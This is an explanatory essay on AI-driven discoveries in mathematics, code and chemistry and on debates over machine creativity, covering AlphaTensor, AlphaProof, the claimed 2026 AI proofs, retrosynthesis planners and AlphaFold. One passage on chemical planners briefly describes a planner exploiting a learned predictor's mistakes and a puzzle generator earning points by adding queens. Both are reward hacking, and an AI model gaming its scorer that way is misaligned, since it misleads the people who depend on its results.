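In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor got no lower than 49 multiplications for this size, but it found more than 14,000 different ways to reach 49. Mathematicians had known only one, which uses Strassen's method twice. AlphaTensor also cut the multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76, and it rediscovered Strassen's method and the best known method for 3 × 3 matrices.

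AlphaTensor solved several small cases of multiplying a list of numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix (one in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal). Its designers noticed a pattern in the solutions, extended it to any size n and proved that it works. The resulting method needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, or 54 for n = 10, about half as many as earlier methods needed.

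Researchers quickly improved on some of AlphaTensor's records. MetaFilter's *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022) linked to a reply by Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer one week after the AlphaTensor paper came out. AlphaTensor had multiplied 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer transformed its method step by step until they could remove one multiplication, leaving 95. By 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole had reached 93 with a search that imposes symmetry on the solution.

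The record for 4 × 4 matrices in other kinds of arithmetic fell later, as Dumas and colleagues describe.

| Year | Found by | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | Any |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| 2024 | Igor Kaporin, by numerical optimisation | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Rational numbers |

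AlphaEvolve is a later DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, and an evolutionary procedure keeps the highest-scoring ones. For matrix multiplication, the models improved a program that searches for decompositions. Kaporin had already announced a similar result, though Dumas and colleagues cite independent work showing that the two methods are not equivalent.

Dumas and colleagues then converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that doesn't need complex numbers. Their version uses fractions such as ½, while AlphaTensor's moves could contain only numbers from a fixed list, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a fixed list might exclude good algorithms, much as AlphaZero's settings can keep a good move out of its search.

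### The exponent is exactly 9/4

AlphaTensor looked for practical ways to multiply small matrices. Theorists instead study how fast the number of operations must grow as N × N matrices get very large. They call the smallest possible power of N the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the result alone has N² entries, and many researchers expected it to be 2. By 2026, decades of research had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371.

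According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication with AI-generated proofs. An upper bound below 2.258 came in late September, followed by a bound of 9/4 = 2.25 on 2 October. On 24 November, a 111-page paper proved that no method can do better.

Several researchers re-proved the October result. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave an explicit algorithm, which the original argument lacked. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave another. Pass works with polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². The key trick saves multiplications when multiplying one polynomial by many others.

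1. Multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on.
2. Shift the results and add them up. Everything in between cancels, leaving the first product at one end and the last at the other. The first product can then be read off and the others worked out from it in turn, which gives c + 1 products from c multiplications.
3. Each input is now slightly longer, which uses up the gain. But if c is large enough, there is a stretch of zeros between the two ends of the sum.
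4. Put the middle part of one more product in this gap. This needs no longer inputs, so c multiplications now give c + 2 results.

Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain, and a conversion back to matrices gives an exponent as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the record before OpenAI's results. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning it would be useful only for matrices far too large to exist in practice.

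The November proof works by contradiction. OpenAI had proved a minimum size for certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Maier explains that a faster method could be used to compress these networks below that size. OpenAI wrote the theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The value of such a check became clear in October, when the company withdrew three other AI-generated papers, none of which had been checked in Lean, after a sign error.

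AlphaTensor's game could not have produced this theorem, because a finished game shows only that a certain number of multiplications is enough. The theorem's formula for a fixed size gives only a weak bound for small matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, it shows that at least 12 multiplications are needed, far below the 47 or 48 used by the best known methods.

### AlphaDev's shorter sorting routines

In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind applied a similar approach to computer code. Their program, AlphaDev, built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. The position was the code written so far and its effect on the computer's memory, and the score depended on whether the code sorted test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. Sorting programs break long lists into short pieces, so they call such routines very often.

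AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the code in a widely used C++ library, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it matched the existing code's 28 instructions. The library's maintainers adopted the new routines. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

The routine for three numbers saves an instruction at the point where it has to find the smallest of A, B and C. B is already no larger than C by then, so the routine only has to take the smaller of A and B. DeepMind compared this shortcut with move 37.

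Many programmers thought the comparison was too generous. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the original code to the language model GPT-4 and got it to suggest removing the same instruction. This suggests that the step was small, though it doesn't show that the idea was widely known, since he had asked about a specific piece of code. The following month Cassio Neri published a routine for three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later found short sorting routines much more quickly than AlphaDev had, using a systematic search with no learning. AlphaDev's routine was new to the library and improved code that many people had used for years, but the evidence that it required an unusual idea is weak.

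### AlphaProof and the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, plays a game whose positions are statements in Lean that still need a proof. A move is a line of Lean code, such as one that starts an induction or applies a known theorem. Lean then works out what remains to be proved, and the game ends when nothing is left. AlphaProof loses a point for each move, so shorter proofs score better. If a move splits a statement into several parts, the program has to prove them all, so it judges the position by the hardest part, much as a chess program has to be ready for its opponent's best reply.

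AlphaProof's network first learned from a large amount of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean, so it did not start from random moves. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practice on. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them, and it learned from these attempts.

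DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Students have nine hours in total, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single problem. During that time it generated many variations of the problem and trained on them.

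Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers helped mark the solutions and was impressed by a construction that was far from obvious. AlphaProof produced the proofs itself and Lean checked them, but the problem setters already had solutions, so in Boden's terms this is psychological creativity. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. By then, language models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal standard at that year's Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary prose.

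### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 language-model systems moved from contest problems to famous open ones. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. It implies that a smooth formula estimating the number of primes up to any number x is never off by much more than √x.

In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had worked through and understood. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with the company's language model, Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, notes that the written form ran to more than 250,000 pages.

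The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted it. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof.

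*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter from Alpöge that is unusually specific about who did what. Alpöge had been working on combining two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right setting in which to try them on the real problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives the example of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The argument needed a long chain of them, and Claude suggested how long it should be.

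The argument derives from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for an easier problem related to the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

The table compares the five main results.

| Result | What people supplied | What the system found | Check | New? |
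|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | The game, the allowed numbers, random practice boards | 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications modulo 2, and better methods for other sizes | Anyone can multiply the method out | Yes, though people beat one record within days |
| AlphaDev | The sorting task, the instructions, a score for speed | One instruction fewer for three numbers, four fewer for five | Test inputs and the library's maintainers | New to the library, but a small step |
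| AlphaProof | Human text and proofs, a million problems, hand-translated contest problems | Proofs for three of six Olympiad problems | Lean and human markers | New proofs of results the setters already had |
| Exponent of 9/4 | Human text, the question and Strassen's theory | A better bound, and a proof that it is the best possible | Lean, plus outside proofs of the first half | Yes, and contrary to what many experts expected |
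| Riemann hypothesis | Human text, the question, months of guidance from an expert | Much of the argument, including many of its decisive steps | Lean and several independent checkers | Yes |

### What freedom from human data adds

In 2026, systems trained on human text proved things that no human had managed to prove. These results contradict a strong reading of Silver and Hassabis's claim that AlphaGo Zero succeeded because it was free from the limits of human knowledge. On that reading, a system that learns from people can't go far beyond what they know. Move 37 had already suggested otherwise, because AlphaGo had learned from human games.

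Defenders of self-play can reply that language models do more than imitate text. Developers also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which is close to what AlphaZero does. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". On this view, a program goes beyond what it was taught by checking its attempts with a reliable test, and whether it started from human examples or random moves matters much less. All five results in the table fit this view, since each had a test that didn't depend on anyone's taste. But no experiment has separated the effect of the text from the effect of trial and error. That would require training one system on the same text without trial and error and another in Lean without any text.

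The second of those systems might never make progress. The rules of chess define winning, which gives a program a goal, but Lean's rules determine only whether a proof is valid, not which statements are worth proving. The Riemann hypothesis depends on definitions that mathematicians built up over more than a century, and a program that started from nothing would need someone to give it the question. Even AlphaTensor, which had seen no human algorithms, relied on people to translate its problem into tensors.

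Training without human data still makes it much easier to show that a system's result is original. AlphaTensor clearly found Strassen's method for itself. A language model's output of the same seven multiplications is not evidence of originality, because the method is in countless textbooks. A system trained on text has to produce results that nobody had before, and small records are poor tests because their novelty can be hard to establish. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications came after a similar one by Kaporin, and it takes some algebra to show that the two are different. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859, would clearly be new.

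A language model's result can also depend heavily on the person using it. Torres summarizes Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Close guidance therefore can't explain everything these systems have found, but it was part of the Riemann proof, and Alpöge's own account is still the best source on how much Claude contributed.

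## Search and learning in chemistry

A computer can check a matrix method or a Lean proof by itself, but someone usually has to run a chemical reaction to find out whether it works. Chemistry is therefore a harder test of AlphaZero's method than mathematics, even though planning how to make a molecule looks a lot like a game.

### Planning a synthesis backwards

Chemists usually plan a synthesis backward from the target molecule, a method called retrosynthesis. They ask which reaction could produce the target, then how to make its ingredients, and stop when they can buy everything they need. Aspirin, for example, comes from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A chemist who couldn't buy salicylic acid could make it from phenol and carbon dioxide.

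*Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* traces automated planning back to the American chemist E. J. Corey, who in 1972 wrote reaction rules in a form computers could use. Experts kept writing rules and scoring formulas by hand for decades, much as chess programmers did.

Retrosynthesis can be treated as a one-player game. A position is the set of molecules that the player still has to make or buy. A move replaces one molecule with the ingredients for it, and the player wins when every molecule in the set is available. Games rarely last more than 15 to 20 moves, but a position can have more than 40,000 possible moves, compared with about 250 in Go.

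Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, adapted AlphaGo to this game. They had called an earlier version "AlphaChem", in *Towards "AlphaChem"* (2017). Their program took its moves from 12.4 million published reactions. For each reaction, software recorded which bonds changed, and the researchers kept the 301,671 patterns that had occurred at least three times. Three networks then guided the tree search:

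- The policy network ranks the patterns for a given molecule. Its first choice matched the published reaction 31% of the time, and one of its top 50 matched 72.5% of the time. The search considers at most 50.
- A filter network rejects reactions that are unlikely to work. Databases rarely include failures, so the researchers generated 100 million presumed ones, such as reactions at the wrong place on a molecule.
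- A small, fast network plays a new position through to the end with a shorter list of 17,134 patterns. The position scores 1 if every molecule turns out to be available, −1 if the attempt fails, and something in between if only some of the molecules are available.

The search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero to choose which move to follow. It evaluates positions with quick playouts instead of a value network, while AlphaGo used both.

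The researchers trained the networks on reactions published before 2015 and tested the program on 497 molecules that chemists first reported later. They compared it with best-first search, which always extends the plan with the best score so far. All three methods in the table used the same reaction patterns.

| Method | Solved within 5 seconds | Solved within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with networks | over 80% | 92% |
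| Best-first search, scored by the policy network | 40% | 71% |
| Best-first search, scored by a handwritten formula | 0% | 4% |

With up to three runs of 300 seconds, tree search solved 95% of the molecules and took 13 seconds on average. The handwritten formula took more than 400 seconds. The preprint gives the formula's solve rate as 55.5% in a table and 45.6% in the text.

"Solved" means only that the program found a path from the target to available ingredients using its own patterns. To see whether the routes were plausible, Segler and colleagues asked 45 graduate-level chemists in China and Germany to choose between the program's route and a published route to the same molecule, without knowing where either came from. Over nine molecules, the chemists chose the program's route 57% of the time. *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI* (2018), the final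 version in *Nature*, describes the two kinds of route as equivalent on average. In a separate test against routes from the older method, the chemists chose the new program's routes 68% of the time.

Neither the chemists nor the organisers knew which route was the program's. But the two routes in each pair had to have the same number of steps, which favoured the program by leaving out any molecule for which it needed a longer route. Nobody made the molecules to test the routes. Segler and colleagues say that their method could not handle natural products, the often complicated molecules that living things make, and could not reliably handle the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms.

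For one drug intermediate, the program took 5.4 seconds to find the same six-step route that chemists had published in 2015, after its training data ended. The program can't have copied the route, but it built it entirely from known kinds of reaction. Of the reactions published after 2014, 18% fitted no earlier pattern, and the program could not have proposed any of them.

### Planners that learn from their own attempts

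AlphaGo had learned from human games, and Segler's program from reactions run by human chemists. In *Learning retrosynthetic planning through self-play*, Schreck, Coley and Bishop (2019) trained a planner on its own attempts. It still used about 60,000 patterns from published reactions as its rules, and a separate network, trained on 5.4 million published reactions, cut these to fewer than 50 likely ones for most molecules. The planner learned from its own attempts which of the remaining patterns led to short routes.

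They measured a plan by the number of reactions in it. The lowest cost of making a molecule is then

cost = 1 + the sum of the costs of its ingredients,

using whichever reaction makes this smallest. Suppose one reaction makes the target from A, which is for sale, and B, which takes two more reactions. That costs 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If another reaction makes it from C, which takes only one more, the cost is 2 and the planner should choose C. A molecule that the planner still could not buy after ten steps cost 10, and one that no pattern could make cost 100.

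The planner started with random guesses at these costs. In each of 1,000 rounds, it tried to find routes to about 100,000 target molecules, and a network learned from the results to predict the cost of any molecule. The planner found complete routes for 73% of about 25,000 molecules it had not seen, compared with 64% for a handwritten rule that splits each molecule into parts of similar size. Its routes were shorter than the rule's for 31% of the molecules and longer for about 10%.

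The handwritten rule can be short-sighted because chemists sometimes have to make a molecule more complicated before they can simplify it. For example, they may need to attach a temporary protecting group, which shields one part of the molecule while they change another. AlphaZero's sacrifices similarly leave it behind on material for a while. A planner that learns from complete routes can discover when the added complexity is worthwhile.

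Schreck and colleagues expected self-taught programs to outperform human experts soon, as they had in chess and Go. That was optimistic, partly because the methods needed more adaptation than the comparison suggests. According to *Retro* (2020), the tree searches used in Go cannot be applied directly to chemistry. The search space is more complicated, and a tree whose nodes are whole positions is very inefficient because the program may analyse the same molecule again in each position where it appears. *Retro* therefore builds its tree from individual molecules and reactions.

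*Generating diversity and securing completeness in algorithmic retrosynthesis* explains how retrosynthesis can be treated as a two-player game. The first player chooses a reaction, and the second chooses which of its ingredients the first must make next. The first player wins by reaching an ingredient that can be bought. A strategy that wins whatever the second player chooses is a complete synthesis plan, because it covers every ingredient.

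More recent planners rely less on explicit search. In *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning*, Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by trial and error to write out an entire route. According to *Tango*, however, improvements in predicting single steps have not always carried over to real-world performance.

### One route in the laboratory

In *ChemBART*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner's route by making the molecule. Their language model first learned chemistry by filling in missing parts of reactions, mostly from patents. It then learned a policy and a value, which guided a Monte Carlo tree search, from 12,000 examples generated by the team's earlier planner. That planner combined tree search with learning from its own results, so the approach is fairly close to AlphaZero's.

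The chemists chose a compound designed to block two proteins that restrain the immune system. The published route had six steps and an overall yield of 6.5% of the theoretical maximum. The program proposed making the compound's two halves separately and joining them late in the synthesis.

The joining step yielded only 10% at first. The chemists tried other conditions and found an acid that raised this to 67%, for an overall yield of 35%. At the original 10%, the whole route would have yielded about 5%, slightly less than the published route's 6.5%. The program contributed a good plan, and the chemists' improvements made it much better than the old route. Li and colleagues report a gain of 27%, presumably percentage points, measured from an ingredient that both routes share. This is a fairer figure than the difference between 35% and 6.5%.

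This is one molecule from a set of 53, which the team picked as representative, so it doesn't show how often such plans work. It is still much better evidence than a solve rate, because the molecule was actually made.

### AlphaFold learned from experiments

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small units that make up the protein. People often present it as AlphaZero's successor because DeepMind built both and gave them similar names, but it is a very different kind of system, with no opponent, moves or tree search.

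John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures. Scientists had worked these out by experiment over several decades. In People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026), the structural biologist Daniela Rhodes recalls that researchers needed 21 years to get from the first crystals of one DNA-packaging structure to the positions of its atoms.

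AlphaFold also compares the target with related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines these clues with patterns from known structures, then outputs the position of each atom and a confidence estimate.

One part of AlphaFold's training looks a little like self-play. The researchers used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 proteins whose structures were unknown, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the real structures, which improved its accuracy. But a chess program that is confidently wrong eventually loses games and is corrected by the results, whereas only the real structures could correct confident mistakes in AlphaFold's own predictions.

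The main test of AlphaFold was CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished, then compare the predictions with experimental results. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* therefore cites CASP as an example of testing against experiment instead of expert opinion. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how many amino acids lie close to their correct positions. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins, up from under 60 for the first version in 2018. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

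AlphaFold therefore did not just look up answers, because the answers were not available. But it is much less reliable when a protein has few known relatives or behaves unlike most of the proteins in the archive:

- Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when AlphaFold had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.
- Some proteins switch between two different shapes. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold captured only one of seven confirmed cases outside its training set, despite about 280,000 attempts. It succeeded on 35% of those that were probably in the set, and they attribute some of these successes to memorisation.
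- AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, also predicts where small molecules attach to a protein. Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the amino acids of a binding site so that the molecule should no longer have fitted there, and the program often put it in the same place anyway.

The last result suggests that the network sometimes recognises a familiar protein without modelling the forces that hold the molecule in place. This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Both systems do very well on typical cases but fail where a basic understanding of the situation would have helped.

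According to Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, DeepMind has released over 200 million predicted structures, which more than 3.3 million scientists have used. Most are new in the sense that nobody had determined the structure before. They are very valuable, and Hassabis and Jumper shared a Nobel prize for the work. But the predictions all answer one question that people had already asked, and Rhodes stresses that each is "still a prediction".

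### Why a laboratory resists self-play

AlphaZero needed exact rules, games that took little compute to play, and a clear result. Chemistry lacks all of these, and the shortcuts researchers use instead cause other problems.

A program can calculate the exact position after a chess move, but the patterns in a retrosynthesis program only record that similar molecules once reacted in a certain way. A different group of atoms nearby may block the reaction or cause a different one, and expert chemists often fail to predict this too. Segler and colleagues point out that checking a reaction reliably takes either an experiment or a detailed quantum-chemical calculation, and the calculation is usually slower. They therefore ruled out learning from millions of games of self-play.

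AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A laboratory that ran 1,000 reactions a day would need about 120 years to run even one reaction per game. Laboratories can run many small reactions in parallel, but setting this up is difficult. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, reports that the chemistry company Molecule.one struggled to automate a laboratory because the whole way of working was designed around people.

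MuZero learned a model of its games and planned with it, and chemists can similarly plan with learned models such as Segler's filter network. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) rewards a planner when a forward check predicts that the proposed ingredients would produce the target. The check takes little enough computation to be used in trial-and-error training. But MuZero's model learned from games that followed the true rules, so its mistakes led to real losses. A chemical planner that trains only against a predictor can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, much as the puzzle generator of Feng and colleagues earned points by adding queens. Routes that score highly with both networks might then fail in the lab.

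Scoring a route is also difficult. Schreck and colleagues list the price of materials, the number of steps, the yield of each step, the effort of purifying the product, waste and safety as factors, and they suggest that judging a route accurately may be harder than finding one. Counting steps is easy but can mislead. A planner that minimises steps would choose a two-step route with a 5% yield at each step, which gives 0.25% overall, over a three-step route with a 90% yield at each step, which gives 73%.

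Even what counts as a win depends on which ingredients are available. A supplier's new catalogue can make a difficult molecule easy to synthesize, and a value network trained on the old catalogue will then misjudge it. Li and colleagues had to remove some very expensive compounds from the list of purchasable ones so that the program would keep looking for a way to make them.

Retrosynthesis suits AlphaZero's method better than most problems in chemistry do, because the reaction rules people have extracted are good enough to plan with. A program can search millions of routes, and chemists only have to test a few. The weakest point of this approach is that the search can't discover reactions its rules leave out.

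### New results and fast retrieval

Matching a published route is the most common evidence that a planner works, but it is weak evidence of originality. *RetroDFM-R* (2025) reports that its model's first suggestion for the last step in making the asthma drug salmeterol matched the published procedure. ChemBART reproduced published routes for 11 drugs approved in 2025, but people chose each step from its suggestions. Such matches suggest that the proposals are sensible, but they can't show that the program would find something chemists had missed. If the route was in the training data, the program may have memorized it.

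Retrieval is harder to rule out with general-purpose language models because they are trained on so much text. In a test that repeated the conditions of early CASP contests, such models beat the best automated methods of the time. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, attributes their ability to remembered proteins. CASP's organisers avoided this problem by using unpublished structures, but rerunning an old contest with a new model removes that protection.

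Synthesis planning can also be tested on unpublished targets. In *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, Kamber (2026) describes a test by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Three professors supplied four targets that their own groups were making or had made. Three Claude models each planned one route per target without access to the literature, and the professors did not know which model had written which route. The routes had 10 to 35 steps. Noah Burns of Stanford compared them to "initial retros [retrosynthetic plans] I expect from early-year grad students".

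Parts of several routes matched chemistry that the groups had tried, which is good evidence of independent planning, since the models couldn't have read the groups' work. In two of the three professors' tests, however, the models kept to well-established reactions and did not look for a surprising shortcut. Planners face a trade-off between reliability and variety. Li and colleagues' program solved 88.7% of 53 recent molecules when it kept to its most probable suggestions, but its routes were rather conservative. Random sampling produced more varied routes, but also more reactions that were unlikely to work, and solved 83% to 85%.

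The clearest new results come from systems whose proposals have been tested in a laboratory. Molecule.one and Google DeepMind used the language model Gemini 4 to develop a process that joins two common kinds of molecule, amines and aldehydes, and then removes the nitrogen atom between them, all in one vessel. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that it took 31 days to get from the idea to a confirmed result. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the products do not appear in two very large catalogues of compounds. Both halves of the process use known chemistry, so in Boden's terms this is a new combination of familiar ideas. Сизов adds that the project would have failed without people, though the AI saved them much of the work.

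New molecules can pass the same kind of test. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, so laboratory tests were essential for telling good designs from bad.

None of these systems learned chemistry from scratch by self-play. Among the laboratory successes, ChemBART's tree search is the closest to AlphaZero, but the better route it planned still relied on reactions from patents. Self-play has helped chemists choose among known reactions, while the new reaction came from a language model that was trained on human chemistry and could test its proposals in a laboratory.

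## Arguments for and against calling it original

Testing a chemical reaction proposed by a machine cannot by itself settle whether the machine was original. People who agree on what happened in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol still disagree about whether AlphaGo played creatively, partly because they expect different things of a creator. Some look for an answer that nobody supplied, while others look for a particular way of thinking, a freely chosen goal or a new question.

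### Silver: nobody gave it the answers

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, makes the boldest claim. The subtitle of MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) quotes him as crediting AlphaZero with "the essence of creativity". In the interview he was slightly more cautious, calling a system that builds its knowledge from scratch "almost the essence of creativity".

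Silver said AlphaZero's insights are creative because humans did not give them to the program. He thought Stockfish's reliance on human judgements made it hard for the engine to understand a fundamentally different kind of position. He described a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish rated its own position as winning.

The evidence supports Silver on the source of the ideas, since AlphaZero arrived at the standard human openings without seeing a human game. But he also said that "every single step is a creative leap", and his criterion of independence from people does seem to imply that. By that criterion, AlphaZero made a creative leap when it learned that a queen is worth more than a pawn, which is in any beginner's book. KataGo made one when it learned to misjudge ring-shaped groups, since nobody taught it that either. Independence from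 people therefore shows where an idea came from, but not whether it was new or good.

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in a 2025 essay that human data limits what systems trained on it can achieve. A system that imitates human thinking inherits its errors. One that had learned from people 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and would have needed to make and test predictions to do better. Human ratings impose a limit too, because a system rewarded only for actions people approve of in advance can't learn a strategy they underrate.

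Move 37 fits the point about ratings well, because some commentators first took it for a mistake, and a program that needed their approval for each move would probably have learned to avoid it. Both that move and the Riemann proof came from systems that had first learned from people, which is harder to reconcile with the point about imitation. Silver and Sutton could reply that neither system relied on imitation alone, and that one of their own examples, AlphaProof, started from human proofs.

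In the 2019 interview, Silver conceded that a person doesn't need another 2,000 years to work out how to play a game when its rules change, whereas AlphaZero's results came from a massive amount of computing on one task. He also wanted systems to learn more like a baby, which picks up skills by playing with toys and has no final goal. AlphaZero always worked toward a goal that DeepMind had chosen.

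### Hassabis: move 37 was not yet invention

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, rates AlphaGo's achievement lower than Silver does. According to Uzwyshyn, Hassabis divides AI creativity into three levels. Interpolation stays within the existing data, as when a Go program plays what a typical professional would play. Extrapolation, which includes Move 37, goes beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the rules of the field. Invention creates a new paradigm.

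Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 a glimpse of what AI could do. He says that "true original invention" would mean inventing a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. He also calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place, though Lee's account of the game leaves that in doubt.

Inventing a game is a demanding test, but the result is hard to judge. Cameron Browne's program Ludi had already invented a game good enough to sell, so the difficulty must lie in inventing one that is "deep" and "worthy of study". People took many centuries to establish that Go is both. Researchers could partly replace that process by training an AlphaZero-style program on the new game and counting the distinct levels of skill it passes through, since a shallow game has few. People would still need to judge the game's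 elegance.

Hassabis's other benchmark is Einstein's physics. Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, asks whether a model with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity, and answers that it probably could not. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives a more exact version, in which the system would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and would have to derive, without hints, Einstein's 1905 results on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². Hassabis treats original thought of this kind as a condition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he now expects in two to three years, down from three to five at the start of 2026.

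The 1901 cutoff matters because a system could get some of the way to Einstein's 1905 papers by combining results and ideas that physicists already had. They had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium they believed carried light. Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that moving objects contract, and Max Planck had just proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. Lorentz and Henri Poincaré came close to special relativity themselves. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, is the harder test because he had much less observational evidence to guide him.

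Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) builds its argument on Einstein's case. Zahavy, who led the experiments with Penrose's chess positions, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of inference into deduction, induction and abduction. Someone who knows that every bean in a bag is white can deduce that the next handful will be white. Someone who draws many white handfuls can infer by induction that all the beans are white. Someone who finds white beans on a table and guesses that they came from the bag is using abduction. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and he could not deduce his axioms because they were the starting point.

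AlphaZero never had to find its own axioms, because DeepMind gave it the rules. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came ten months after Zahavy's paper, is consistent with his division, since it derives a theorem from accepted premises. But it makes the division look less clean, because somebody or something had to guess which constructions to try, and Claude suggested some of them. Such guesses differ from a new physical theory mainly in that Lean can check the finished proof, while testing a theory requires observations.

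Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, objects to this kind of requirement. Days after the proof, a colleague told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, which is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That is a fair criticism of anyone who adopted the requirement after the proof, but Hassabis held it earlier. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he says inventing new conjectures was always one of his benchmarks, and he told CMSWire that AGI means coming up with "a breakthrough conjecture" as well as solving one.

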